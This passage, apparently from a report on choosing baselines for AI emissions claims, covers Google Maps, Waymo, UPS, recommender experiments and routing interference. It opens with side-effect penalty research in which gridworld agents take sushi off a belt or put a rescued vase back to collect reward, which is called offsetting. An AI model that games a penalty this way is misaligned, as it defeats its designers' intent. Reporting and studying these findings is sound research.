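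### The same choice in AI safety research

Researchers in AI safety faced this choice when they tried to stop software agents from causing collateral damage. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and its designers can't list in advance everything it should leave alone. An early approach, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, was to subtract a penalty for disturbing the surroundings. At each step the agent receives

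$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where r is the reward for the task in state s_t after action a_t, s_{t+1} is the state that follows, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state. The function d measures how far the two states differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small simulated worlds made of grid squares.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, which corresponds to conditions before deployment. One of the grid worlds is a sushi restaurant where a hungry customer eats any dish that reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. But eating a dish is irreversible, and the baselinePenalty counted that change against the agent even though the customer caused it. With two of the three difference measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt to prevent this.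 Similarly, if a carrier penalized its route planner for every tonne above last year's total, the planner could lower its penalty by rejecting parcels, provided the software had that option.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything, much like the no-system baseline. It solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. In another grid world, a vase on a belt will fall and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward. An intact vase therefore counts as a departure from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. It happens because the penalty treats benefits as disturbances. Anyone who uses this method for environmental accounts has to separate good changes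 from bad ones.

At each step, the stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action. The agent is penalized only once for each change, so it has no reason to undo it, and it behaved well in both the sushi and the vase worlds. Some effects are delayed, as when a vase placed on the belt breaks two steps later, so the researchers also have to simulate what happens afterwards with and without the action.

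The closest commercial counterpart is a test of a new algorithm against the previous one, and both comparisons take everything the system did earlier as given. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash at any moment, so the agent pays no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A carrier could have a milder form of this problem. After ten years with a route planner, its drivers may no longer know how to plan routes themselves. Switching the software off for a week would then make it look more valuable than it would if compared with drivers who had never stopped planning.

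Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that the field needs a new baseline. They point out that offsetting is sometimes right. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, or the wind may knock over a vase, but the stepwise baseline does not reward it for closing the door. They also discuss environments so sensitive that any action changes countless details, where a penalty may fail to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Road traffic is somewhat like this, since one rerouted van slightly alters the position of many other cars. Totals such as kilometres driven are therefore more useful to an investigator than the movements of individual vehicles.

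Krakovna and colleagues could calculate their baselines exactly because they had a perfect model of each grid world. Nobody has such a model for a city or a shop's customers, so companies have some freedom to choose a baseline that makes their systems look better. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the side effects of AI agents, guards against this by fixing the default action in a contract beforehand. The agent's operator then cannot choose a more favourable one after seeing the charge. Companies could provide some of the same protection by publishing their baselines before they have any results.

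### Google, Waymo and UPS

Google estimates that fuel-efficient routing in Google Maps reduced emissions by more than 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. Google's *AI for sustainability* describes the method. When a user asks for directions, a model predicts how much fuel or electricity each route would take. If the most economical route is only slightly slower than the fastest and would save a meaningful amount of energy, Maps recommends it. Google then compares the fuel used on the economical routes that drivers chose with the fuel it predicts they would have used on the fastest ones. Google states that nobody has independently verified the result.

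The baseline here is Google Maps with travel time as its only objective. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of adding fuel use to the objective if all the drivers would otherwise have taken the fastest route. But some would have taken the more fuel-efficient route anyway, out of habit or because they dislike motorways. If a third would have, and their trips are typical, the saving is closer to 2 million tonnes than 3 million.

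Google's 3-million-tonne estimate leaves out drivers who would have used another app or none, trips that people would have made by train or not at all, and changes in other people's traffic. It therefore can't show whether navigation apps raise or lower fuel use overall, since the fastest route may use more fuel than the one a driver would have picked without an app. Google has also run an experiment in ten cities, but it describes the estimate as based on a model's predictions.

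In September 2025, 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route and saved an estimated 2.1 million litres of fuel, or about 47 millilitres each. A modest bias in the fuel model could account for much of such a small difference, and averaging over millions of trips would not remove the bias.

Google uses the user's first request as the baseline for another feature, which suggests walking or public transport. It counts a trip as shifted away from driving if the user asks for driving directions, sees the suggestion and then starts navigation on foot or by public transport. A user who asked for driving directions only to compare the options would count too. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) adds the estimates for nine products, including thermostats, fuel-efficient routing and Waymo, to get a total of 41 million tonnes for 2025. The products have different baselines, so the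 total does not measure the difference between the real world and any single alternative.

The robotaxi company Waymo says that every 500,000 of its trips prevent about 530 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. In *A sustainable way to move*, Waymo multiplies an average trip of about 4.4 miles by an assumed 1.5 passengers to get 6.6 passenger-miles. At 161 grams per passenger-mile, each trip avoids 1,063 grams.

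The 161 grams come from California's Clean Miles Standard, which sets an annual emissions target for ride-hailing companies. The late-2025 version of Waymo's *Avoided Emissions Methodology* assumes that a typical ride-hailing trip meets this target exactly, so the figure is a legal requirement rather than a measurement. The target falls to 110 grams in 2027 and to zero in 2030, so the same trip will count as avoiding 726 grams in 2027 and nothing from 2030, whatever other companies' cars emit by then. Waymo also uses the Californian target in other states, and argues that this may understate the savings there because fewer of the cars are electric. That is a fair point about the cars, but it leaves open whether a ride-hailing trip is the right comparison.

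In its method, Waymo quotes guidance that a baseline should describe what would most likely happen without the product, but then assumes that every passenger would have taken another company's ride-hailing car. This leaves out passengers who would have driven themselves, caught a bus, walked or stayed at home. According to Waymo's survey, about 36% of its San Francisco riders have used the service to connect to other transit. This suggests that robotaxis sometimes support public transport, but it does not show how often, or how those riders would otherwise have reached the station.

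Waymo also sets its own emissions at zero, because the Californian rule counts only tailpipe emissions. The company buys renewable electricity where it can and certificates to cover the rest. The miles its cars drive empty therefore add nothing to the total, although the company can measure them. No trip can count as increasing emissions either, because the method subtracts zero from a baseline that is never negative.

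UPS credits ORION with saving 10 million gallons of fuel and 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, as well as the 100 million miles. BSR's *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a case study that draws on interviews with UPS staff, gives these as the savings UPS expected once all its American routes used the software. More than 70% of them did at the time. The figures equal exactly ten miles per gallon and ten kilograms of carbon dioxide per gallon, so UPS probably calculated the tonnes from the miles with rounded factors.

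The baseline for ORION is the system UPS already had. *UPS On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation (ORION) Project*, an account by the operations research society INFORMS, states that ORION's savings are in addition to those from Package Flow Technology, which UPS launched in 2003 to modernize its pickups and deliveries. UPS credits that earlier software with saving another 85,000 tonnes a year. Compared with having neither system, the combined saving would be about 185,000 tonnes a year.

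How UPS measured the miles is less clear. BSR reports that drivers used to compare their performance with previous months on the same route, which showed whether they had improved. According to BSR, UPS replaced this with a comparison against an ideal route, which shows how far a driver falls short of the software's plan. BSR also reports that performance dropped significantly at early sites after the deployment team left, so savings from the first weeks would not necessarily last.

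UPS's comparison leaves out other companies' route planners and the better routes its drivers might have found themselves over the years. It also leaves out a version of ORION that minimizes emissions or disturbance to residents, and the rebound effect of parcels people send only because delivery is cheap. Still, its baseline is more credible than Waymo's, because UPS would deliver largely the same parcels without ORION, whereas many robotaxi passengers had other ways to travel.

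### The trips a robotaxi replaces

A hypothetical robotaxi trip illustrates how much the missing alternatives can matter. Suppose the robotaxi carries a passenger 5 kilometres and 40% of its total driving is empty, so it drives 8.33 kilometres for the trip. If it uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, and each kilowatt-hour causes a third of a kilogram of emissions, the trip causes 556 grams of emissions.

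A petrol car emits about 200 grams per kilometre. On a 5-kilometre trip, the passenger's own car would emit 1,000 grams, while a petrol ride-hailing car would emit 1,667 grams because it also drives about 3.3 kilometres empty. Walking or staying at home would emit nothing. Taking a bus that runs anyway would also add nothing, at least until enough passengers leave for the operator to cut services.

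| Trip the robotaxi replaces | Emissions of that trip (g) | Change caused by the robotaxi (g) | Share in city A | Share in city B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol ride-hailing | 1,667 | −1,111 | 20% | 10% |
| Private petrol car | 1,000 | −444 | 30% | 30% |
| Walking or no trip | 0 | +556 | 50% | 60% |
| Average change per trip | | | −78 | +89 |

The cars, the electricity and the distances are the same in both cities. In city B, one passenger in ten who would have taken a ride-hailing car in city A would instead have walked or stayed at home, and this turns a saving into an increase. If a is the share of trips that replace petrol ride-hailing and b the share that replace private cars, the average change in grams is

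$$\Delta = 556 - 1667a - 1000b$$

The service saves emissions only if more than a third of its trips replace ride-hailing, assuming none replace private-car trips. If none replace ride-hailing, more than 56% must replace private-car trips.

At 500,000 trips a week, the service would cut emissions by 39 tonnes in city A and raise them by 44 in city B. An analyst who assumed that every trip replaced petrol ride-hailing would report a saving of 556 tonnes in either city. Setting the robotaxi's own emissions at zero would also hide the increase in city B, where the average trip would appear to save 467 grams. Cleaner electricity would reduce the robotaxi's emissions of 556 grams per trip, but an investigator has to establish that it did, and still needs to find out what passengers would have done without the service. Investigators can survey passengers, who may not know or remember.

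### What ITU-T L.1480 asks of an assessor

The ITU published its standard for these assessments, Recommendation L.1480, in December 2022. It approved a revised version on 29 July 2025, according to the page for its *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025). Orange staff who helped draft the original explain that an assessor compares two scenarios over the same period, one with the digital tool and one without it. The assessor draws a "consequence tree", a diagram that branches from the use of the tool to each of its effects, and adds up the emissions from effects of all three orders. Data on people's behaviour should come from observation.

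A study of remote working at an Orange site in Rennes shows how much wider effects can change a result. In 2020, 35% of employees worked remotely, for 1.5 days a week. By 2022, 80% did so, for two days. According to slides from the ITU, less travel saved 182.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Commuting that continued and new daily trips added back 55.9 tonnes, home heating 13.9 and videoconferencing 2.1, leaving a net saving of 111 tonnes. Counting only the reduction in travel would have overstated the saving by about 65%.

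The baseline in the Rennes study is remote working in 2020, and the pandemic changed office life between then and 2022. Some of the extra remote working probably had little to do with any particular piece of software. The study can estimate how the change in working habits affected emissions without showing that a digital tool caused the change.

The 2022 edition offers three levels of depth. Companies may publicly use only results from the deepest level, and only after a third party has critically reviewed them. Google's routing estimate, which nobody has independently verified, would not meet that condition as published. According to the ITU's description of the scope, assessors must also distinguish real reductions from smaller increases. If a carrier's emissions rise by 3% when they would otherwise have risen by 5%, the planner has made the increase smaller, but emissions have still risen.

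The standard gives the assessor a lot of choice. Orange explains that the reference scenario is the user's activity without the digital solution "or with a previous digital solution". For ORION, that could mean 185,000 tonnes or 100,000. An assessor can also study a single customer, a company, a city, a country or the world, and the ITU's summary says the revised version covers assessments of everything a technology company supplies to all its customers. Scale affects the baseline, because an assessor can treat the bus timetable as fixed for one robotaxi passenger but not for a whole city. The third-party review helps most if the reviewer asks for the results under other plausible baselines and the company publishes them.

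### An audit of AI climate claims

Companies and institutions often use lists of examples like these to support much broader claims about AI and the climate. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), a campaign network, published an audit of the evidence they cite. Ketan Joshi, the energy analyst who wrote it, searched for prominent publications and identified eight sources containing 154 separate claims that AI reduces emissions. For each claim, he recorded the type of AI and the strongest evidence cited.

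Of the claims in the audit, 26% relied on published academic research, 29% on company publications, and 8% on the media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers, while 36% cited nothing. All but four concerned what the audit calls traditional AI, such as forecasting models and image recognition, rather than chatbots for the general public. Route planners and product recommenders would mostly belong to this group.

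Some of the citations were very weak. The International Energy Agency reported that AI had cut fuel use by 5% across the cruise company Carnival's fleet, citing a website that listed no human authors. Google had also repeated for years a claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Beyond Fossil Fuels traced that claim to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated the figure from its experience with clients.

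The percentages describe a small and uneven sample. Four of the eight sources came from Microsoft or a member of its staff, and two were chapters of the same International Energy Agency report. The audit defines a climate claim as one about a material net decrease in emissions, but it also counts less direct statements, such as the claim that AI could lower the cost of developing nuclear power. It does not mention a second person coding the claims independently, which would have shown how much the results depend on one reader's judgement. The spreadsheet is public, however, so anyone can check the classifications.

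The people behind the audit have a stake in its message. *The AI climate hoax*, the web page for Joshi (2026), lists support from Stand.earth, Friends of the Earth U.S. and other groups that campaign on climate or technology. Joshi has worked with renewable energy companies on data analysis and advocacy. Friends of the Earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* restated the 26% figure as 74% of the claims being "unproven". But the audit checked what each claim cited, not whether it was true, so a claim without a citation may be correct, and one that cites a published paper may rest on a poor baseline. The audit also concludes that there is no credible basis for believing AI's climate benefits will outweigh its harm. This goes further than its evidence, because it did not examine the models behind the global estimates.

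Google's Solar API, which maps the solar potential of rooftops, is a useful case for judging baselines. Google had said the tool would help partners to avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. According to the footnotes, this was the total saving from the solar panels, so the baseline was roofs without panels. Google's figure for 2025 is more than 1.3 million tonnes in the United States. For this figure, Google counts or estimates the buildings that got panels soon after someone looked them up with the tool, but it still credits the tool with all the electricity those panels produce. To find the tool's own effect, Google would have to estimate how many owners would have installed panels without it, and how much less electricity those owners' panels would have generated.

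## Measuring what a recommender adds to consumption

Google credits its rooftop tool with solar panels that some owners would have installed anyway, and online shops face the same problem with recommendations. When a customer clicks on a recommended item and buys it, the shop records a sale through the recommender but doesn't know whether the customer would have found the item alone. The incremental effect of a recommender is the activity that would not have happened without it. Part of this effect may be displacement, where the extra purchase replaces another one, as when someone buys a recommended coat instead of the coat they were looking at. An estimate of emissions needs both the incremental effect and the amount of displacement.

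Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, describe a customer who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Someone shopping for winter clothes might well have searched for a hat next. They call this correlated demand, and Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" list depends on it because the algorithm picks items that the same people tend to buy. A recommender that predicts purchases well will therefore often suggest things people were about to buy. Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Incrementality*, describe the same problem in marketing, where marketers using predictive scores direct effort towards people who would have acted anyway. Earlier estimates that recommenders generate 10 to 30% of a site's activity came from counting clicks, so they include clicks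 on items people would have found anyway.

### Bursts of traffic on Amazon

Sharma and colleagues could not run an experiment on Amazon's website, so they looked for events that resembled one. They used the browsing histories of 2.1 million people who had installed the Bing Toolbar, a browser add-on, and agreed to share their data. Over nine months in 2013 and 2014, these people made 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages. Amazon's web addresses contain a code that shows whether a visitor arrived through a search, a recommendation or some other link. About 30% of all the visits, and more than half of those to shoe pages, came through recommendations.

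To separate cause from correlated demand, the researchers needed what statisticians call an instrument, something that changes the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument was a sudden burst of visitors to one product, such as a book whose author has just appeared on television. The extra visitors see the recommendations on the book's page, and some click on them. But a television appearance can also raise interest in the author's other books, which people might then have searched for. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only the bursts during which direct traffic to the recommended products, from searching and browsing, stayed nearly flat. The causal click-through rate is then

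$$\rho = \frac{\Delta r}{\Delta v}$$

where Δv is the increase in visits to the product and Δr is the increase in clicks on its recommendations.

Suppose a book normally gets 100 visits a day, which lead to 12 clicks on recommendations. After a television appearance it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks, while direct visits to the recommended books do not change. The 1,000 extra visits brought 30 extra clicks, so ρ is 3%. At that rate, the recommender causes at most 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day. At least 9 are "convenience clicks", from people who would have reached the same page another way.

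The real data contained 4,774 bursts on 4,126 products. In each burst, traffic rose to at least five times the previous day's level, the previous week's average and the product's median. The researchers estimated a causal click-through rate of about 3% and concluded that at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommender. If the remaining 25% applies to every kind of recommendation on the site, recommendations caused about 8% of visits to product pages rather than 30%.

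The method assumes that flat direct traffic means flat demand, but the researchers allowed direct traffic to vary by up to 30% of the size of the burst. A stricter limit lowers the estimate, partly because it tends to select recommended products that hardly anyone visits. They consider 25% an upper bound because the calculation assumes that none of the ordinary visitors would have found the recommended product by themselves. It also removes recommendations from one page at a time, whereas customers of a shop with no recommendations at all would learn to search harder.

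Other limits make it harder to apply the result to physical goods. Ebooks, which need no physical delivery, were overrepresented in the bursts. The study covers only one type of recommendation, which Amazon did not personalize for each visitor. It also measures page visits rather than purchases, because the researchers could not identify the encrypted payment pages. People who were already looking for an item may be more likely to buy it than people who discovered it by chance. If those already looking buy twice as often per click, a recommender that causes 25% of clicks causes only about 14% of purchases.

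Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016), in *Split-door criterion*, later used more of the data with a method that does not require a sudden burst of traffic. They divided visits to a recommended product into clicks on the recommendation and direct visits, then searched for 15-day periods in which direct visits varied independently of traffic to the product that recommended it. In those periods, the two products apparently had no source of demand in common, so the researchers could treat the observed click-through rate as causal. Of more than 114,000 pairs of products and periods, over 7,000 passed this test. The causal rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% from simply counting clicks. Depending on the product category, 50 to 80% of the traffic attributed to recommendations by counting clicks would have happened without them.

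The key assumption, called connectedness, is that anything that makes people want both products also affects direct visits to the recommended one. The assumption would fail if some shared interest led people to click on recommendations but never to search. To test how much this could matter, the researchers added an artificial shared interest to their data. The estimate changed substantially only when that interest strongly affected both visits to the first product and clicks on the recommendation. Connectedness seems reasonable for a shop where searching takes a few seconds. But the two studies use the same browsing records, so their agreement is little evidence that the results hold for other years or other shops.

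### Experiments that hide the recommendations

A shop can measure the effect more directly by hiding recommendations from randomly chosen visitors. Kumar and Hosanagar did this with an American fashion retailer for nine weeks in 2015, in *Measuring the Value of Recommendation Links on Product Demand* (2018). Each product page displayed up to four similar items, such as other women's tops, in about 435,000 sessions and none in another 434,000.

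Visitors who saw no recommendations still bought many of the items that the shop would have recommended. They spent 48 cents on these items per product page viewed, compared with 57 cents among visitors who saw the recommendations. They could find the same clothes through search results and category pages, or recognize a designer they liked. By this measure, 15% of the purchases of recommended items were incremental, meaning they would not have happened without the recommendations. The recommendations also increased the number of pages people viewed per session from 2.77 to 3.10. With the extra pages included, daily sales of recommended items rose from 30 to 40 cents for each product in the catalogue, and the incremental share was about 26%.

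Some of those sales replaced sales of the product the visitor was already viewing, which fell from $1.83 to $1.67 per page view. This 16-cent loss was about twice the gain in recommended items. After adjusting for differences between products and days, Kumar and Hosanagar estimated a loss of 1.9% (about 3.5 cents) and a gain of 9% (about 4.3 cents). On either calculation, the loss cancelled most or all of the gain from each page view. Total sales rose mainly because visitors viewed more pages.

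Kumar and Hosanagar report that recommendations raised the combined sales of a product and its recommended items by 11%. This figure seems to count some garments twice, since a jacket bought through a recommendation adds both to the sales of recommended items and to the jacket's own sales. The average product's own sales rose by only about 5%, from $1.13 to $1.19 a day, which is probably a better guide to how much more clothing the shop sold. Even that figure includes clothes that customers later returned, which matters because returns are so common in this business.

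Other experiments have found moderate effects. *How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?* describes a test at an online bookshop, where personalized recommendations made customers 12.4% more likely to buy and raised the value of their baskets by 1.7%. Sharma and colleagues cite a month-long test with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site, in which recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9%.

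Counting clicks can also miss purchases that a recommender causes. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, analysed an experiment on 555,800 customers in which a large online marketplace stopped personalizing the home page for some of them. The new pages displayed 90% fewer products in categories such as clothing, and customers viewed 9% more of those products through search. Their queries became longer and more specific, which suggests that they already knew what they wanted. The pages also displayed four times as many groceries and pieces of furniture, and customers viewed 20% more of these through search as well. When the home page displayed things outside their usual interests, customers tended to type general queries, as people do when an idea is new to them. A shop that counts clicks would credit a sofa bought this way to its search engine,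 even though the home page prompted the search.

Harvard Business Review (2024) reported that purchases fell by 81% in this experiment, which ran on Alibaba's marketplace. The figure probably covers only purchases made through the home page, since that was all the researchers changed. Total purchases must have fallen by less, because Yuan and colleagues found that customers bought more through search when the home page became less relevant. The experiment also replaced good recommendations with poor ones instead of removing them, so its baseline differs from the one at the fashion retailer.

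### Viewing and listening

Research on video and music streaming illustrates how to separate a recommender's influence from people's existing tastes, although streaming involves no parcels. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of what two million American Netflix users chose to watch. It estimates that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the type of algorithm it used a decade earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. In the Netflix experiment described earlier, better recommendations raised viewing time by 0.37%. That result is compatible with these larger estimates because the experiment measured a single improvement over a different baseline, a system that was already good.

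Zielnicki and colleagues also compared users who receive a recommendation for a title with average users who do not. The first group is much more likely to watch it, but 51.3% of the difference exists because Netflix recommends titles to people who already like similar ones. Another 6.8% is the effect that a recommendation would have on anybody, and 41.9% is the additional effect on the people Netflix picks. Crediting the recommender with the whole difference would overstate its effect about twofold. The estimates assume that, among users and titles that look alike to the system, chance effectively determines which titles get a prominent place. The researchers tested the model against a randomized experiment, and its predictions of how viewers switch between titles correlated with the results at 0.86.

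Spotify has used a randomized comparison to change how it chooses recommendations. In a holdout (or holdback) test, a company withholds recommendations from a small random group. Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, used data from such a test to train a version of Spotify's production recommender that predicts how likely a user is to play an item with a recommendation and without one. Spotify then recommended an item only if the first chance was high and the second was low. In a two-week test on millions of users, this reduced the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37% (95% confidence interval −0.86% to +0.21%), so the test detected no loss.

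The two predictions are not directly comparable because they cover different periods. Spotify counts a play after a recommendation only if it happens within minutes or hours, but it gives users who received no recommendation two days to find the item. Vlontzos and colleagues therefore used two separate thresholds instead of subtracting one chance from the other.

The test does not support their further inference that about 93% of the original recommendations were already incremental. It showed that Spotify could drop 7% of recommendations without a detectable loss, but the researchers had set the thresholds to reach a target reduction, and a higher target might have worked too. Many of the remaining recommendations presumably led to no listening. Even if both figures were right, Spotify's 93% would not be comparable with Amazon's 25%, because Amazon's figure is a share of clicks and Spotify's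 is a share of everything the app displayed.

### From purchases to tonnes

Suppose a shop sells a million items a year through recommendations, and making and delivering each one emits 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. Without these corrections, an estimate would attribute all of those sales, and their 10,000 tonnes of emissions, to the recommender.

Now suppose that only 25% of the purchases are incremental, and that 60% of those displace another item with a footprint of 8 kilograms. The 250,000 extra purchases add 2,500 tonnes. The 150,000 purchases they displace would have emitted 1,200 tonnes, so the net increase is 1,300 tonnes, about an eighth of the original figure. In general,

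$$E = N s\,(m - d k)$$

where N is the number of purchases through recommendations, s the incremental share, m the footprint of a recommended item, d the share of incremental purchases that displace something, and k the footprint of the displaced item.

Neither share is known precisely. At the low end, 20% of purchases might be incremental and 90% of those might displace something. The 200,000 extra purchases would then displace 180,000 others, for a net increase of 560 tonnes. At the high end, 50% might be incremental and 30% of those might displace something. The 500,000 extra purchases would then displace 150,000 others, for a net increase of 3,800 tonnes. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

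| Input | Central value | Range | Net increase (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental share | 25% | 20% to 50% | 1,040 to 2,600 |
| Share that displaces another item | 60% | 90% to 30% | 700 to 1,900 |
| Footprint of recommended item | 10 kg | 8 to 12 kg | 800 to 1,800 |
| Footprint of displaced item | 8 kg | 9.6 to 6.4 kg | 1,060 to 1,540 |
| Both shares together | 25% and 60% | 20% and 90% to 50% and 30% | 560 to 3,800 |

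Over these ranges, the incremental share affects the result most, followed by the displaced share. This ranking depends on how well the investigator knows each input. A 10% error in the recommended item's footprint changes the result by 19%, compared with 10% for the same error in the incremental share. But a life cycle assessment can often narrow down the footprint of a known product, while for most shops nobody has published either share.

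There is also little evidence for the central value of 25%. The Amazon estimate is for clicks, while the fashion experiment measured purchases. If 60% of the extra purchases displaced something, the experiment's figures of 15% and 26% would give net increases of 780 and about 1,350 tonnes, respectively.

Whether emissions rise or fall depends on displacement, and the incremental share affects only the size of the change. Emissions fall whenever dk is greater than m. If the displaced items averaged 20 kilograms of emissions each, perhaps because customers bought light jackets instead of heavy coats, the recommender would reduce emissions by 500 tonnes. If they were second-hand clothes at 1 kilogram each, it would add 2,350 tonnes.

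### What a platform's own tests could settle

Platforms already run experiments that could replace much of this guesswork, although outsiders seldom see the results. A shop with a holdout group, whose members see no recommendations, doesn't have to estimate the two shares separately. It can add up the footprints of everything each customer buys, however they found it, and compare the averages for the two groups. If customers with recommendations buy goods with an average footprint of 205 kilograms a year, and the holdout group averages 200, the recommender adds 5 kilograms per customer a year, or 5,000 tonnes for a million customers. This comparison excludes items that people would have found by searching, and it subtracts displacement within the shop.

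To be useful for estimating emissions, the usual commercial test would have to count items and their footprints as well as revenue, include returns, and use the same period for both groups. The shop would also have to state what customers who don't get recommendations see instead.

A holdout test can't detect sales that a recommender takes from other shops. A customer who isn't shown recommendations may buy a similar coat from a competitor, and the test would count the recommended coat as incremental even though total coat sales did not change. The fashion retailer in Kumar and Hosanagar's experiment made only a little over 10% of its sales online, so some of the online gain may have come from its own physical shops. Leaving out such purchases will usually make the recommender's effect on emissions look too large.

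No published study appears to measure a recommender's effect on a household's total consumption. The studies here measure page visits, streams or purchases on one platform. One obstacle is that the change in total consumption can be too small to detect without a very large sample. Suppose a shop accounts for 2% of what a household spends on goods, and its recommender raises the shop's sales by 5% without displacing purchases elsewhere. The household's total spending on goods then rises by 0.1%. If the standard deviation of spending across households is about equal to the mean, a test would need about 16 million households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

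Measuring the effect on clothing spending alone is more practical. If the same shop accounts for 20% of its customers' spending on clothes, a 5% rise in its sales raises their clothing spending by 1%, and about 160,000 households per group would be enough on the same assumption. Adjusting for what each household spent in earlier years would lower the number further. A shop could attempt this with a bank whose customers had agreed to share their card records, though these give only the amounts spent, not the items bought.

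Most tests are also short, at two weeks for Spotify and nine for the fashion retailer. Some purchases that look incremental may only have happened sooner. If a recommendation leads a customer to buy a winter coat in September instead of October, a test that ends in September counts an extra coat. Short tests could also understate the increase, if years of recommendations teach people to browse for entertainment and buy more often. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports that effects in the Netflix experiment were stable or increasing throughout the test, so the gain there did not fade as the novelty wore off. Withholding recommendations from the same customers for several years would reveal more, but those customers would still have the habits they formed before the test began.

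Changes in what sellers produce are harder still to measure, because customers with and without recommendations choose from the same catalogue. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* reports that removing personal data from Alibaba's home page hurt niche merchants most and concentrated the page's recommendations on fewer products. Personalization may therefore keep some small product lines in business. This could mean more small production runs and more unsold stock, or a better match between what factories make and what people want. A holdout test would detect neither effect, because sellers plan production around total sales, nearly all of which come from customers who see recommendations.

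The customers in the two groups can also affect each other, which researchers call interference. Pappalardo and colleagues note that people in a control group are never fully isolated from the choices of those who receive recommendations. If customers with recommendations buy the last hundred jackets in a popular size, held-back customers have to buy something else or nothing, which makes the recommender's effect look larger than it is. The shop may also show held-back customers a bestseller list that reflects purchases prompted by recommendations, which makes the effect look smaller. Withholding recommendations from an entire region would limit both problems if the region had its own stock and bestseller list, but a shop has far fewer regions than customers to compare.

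## Measuring routing and dispatch systems across a city

The effect of a routing system is harder to measure than that of a recommender because drivers share the same roads. A navigation app that reroutes one driver changes the traffic for everyone else, while one shopper's purchases usually have little effect on another's. This interference between drivers rules out the simplest experiment, comparing people who use the system with people who don't.

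### Why comparing users with non-users fails

Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a city every morning on a motorway, and the trip takes 10 + n/50 minutes when n cars use it, so each driver takes 30 minutes. A navigation app then sends 100 of them along another route that always takes 28 minutes. The motorway now carries 900 cars, so it takes 28 minutes too. The app has saved every driver 2 minutes, or 2,000 minutes in total, but an analyst who compares its users with the other drivers finds no difference, because both groups' trips got shorter by the same amount.

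The comparison can also hide harm. If the new route runs through a village and delays 200 local drivers by 15 minutes each, they lose 3,000 minutes, more than everybody else gains. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues) describes real cases. In 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers off congested highways into the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. In October 2024, travellers in the Italian mountains followed Google Maps around a motorway queue and got stuck in local villages.

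Ordinary experiments assume that one person's outcome does not depend on what other people receive, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Cornacchia and colleagues acknowledge that even their randomized simulations violate it, because cars without recommendations still share the roads with cars that have them. They expect this interference to shrink the difference between the two groups, as it does on the motorway.

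Interference can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose every passenger of a ride-hailing company waits 5 minutes for a car. The company tests a new dispatch algorithm on half of them, and the algorithm gives that half the nearest cars. Those passengers now wait 4 minutes and the others wait 6. The test shows an improvement of 2 minutes, although the average wait has not changed.

Researchers can get around this problem in three ways. They can switch a whole city back and forth between two versions of a system, simulate the city's traffic at different levels of use, or estimate from a real city's records what its traffic would have been without the service.

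### Google's experiment in ten cities

In a switchback experiment, a whole market or city alternates between two versions of a system, and investigators compare the periods. Everyone on the road experiences the same version at the same time, so the comparison includes people who don't use the app. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a switchback experiment that Google ran in ten major American cities and published in *Nature Cities*.

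Google selected about 100 road segments in each city that had recurring bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. On treatment days, its algorithm penalised these segments, so Google Maps favoured alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road. On control days, it chose routes as normal. Treatment and control days alternated for six months. Under 2% of the trips Google observed received a different recommendation.

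Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5 to 1.0%. These are median estimates averaged across the cities. On all affected segments, including the roads that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. With a 0.35% increase, a driver who spends 20 minutes on these roads would save about 4 seconds. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the change could cut emissions by thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year.

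The motorway example helps to explain how so few trips could make a difference. An app that gives each driver the fastest route stops moving cars once both routes take 28 minutes, because nobody gains by switching. But every car on the motorway also delays the others. The total driving time on it is n(10 + n/50), so each extra car adds

$$\frac{d}{dn}\left[n\left(10+\frac{n}{50}\right)\right] = 10+\frac{n}{25}$$

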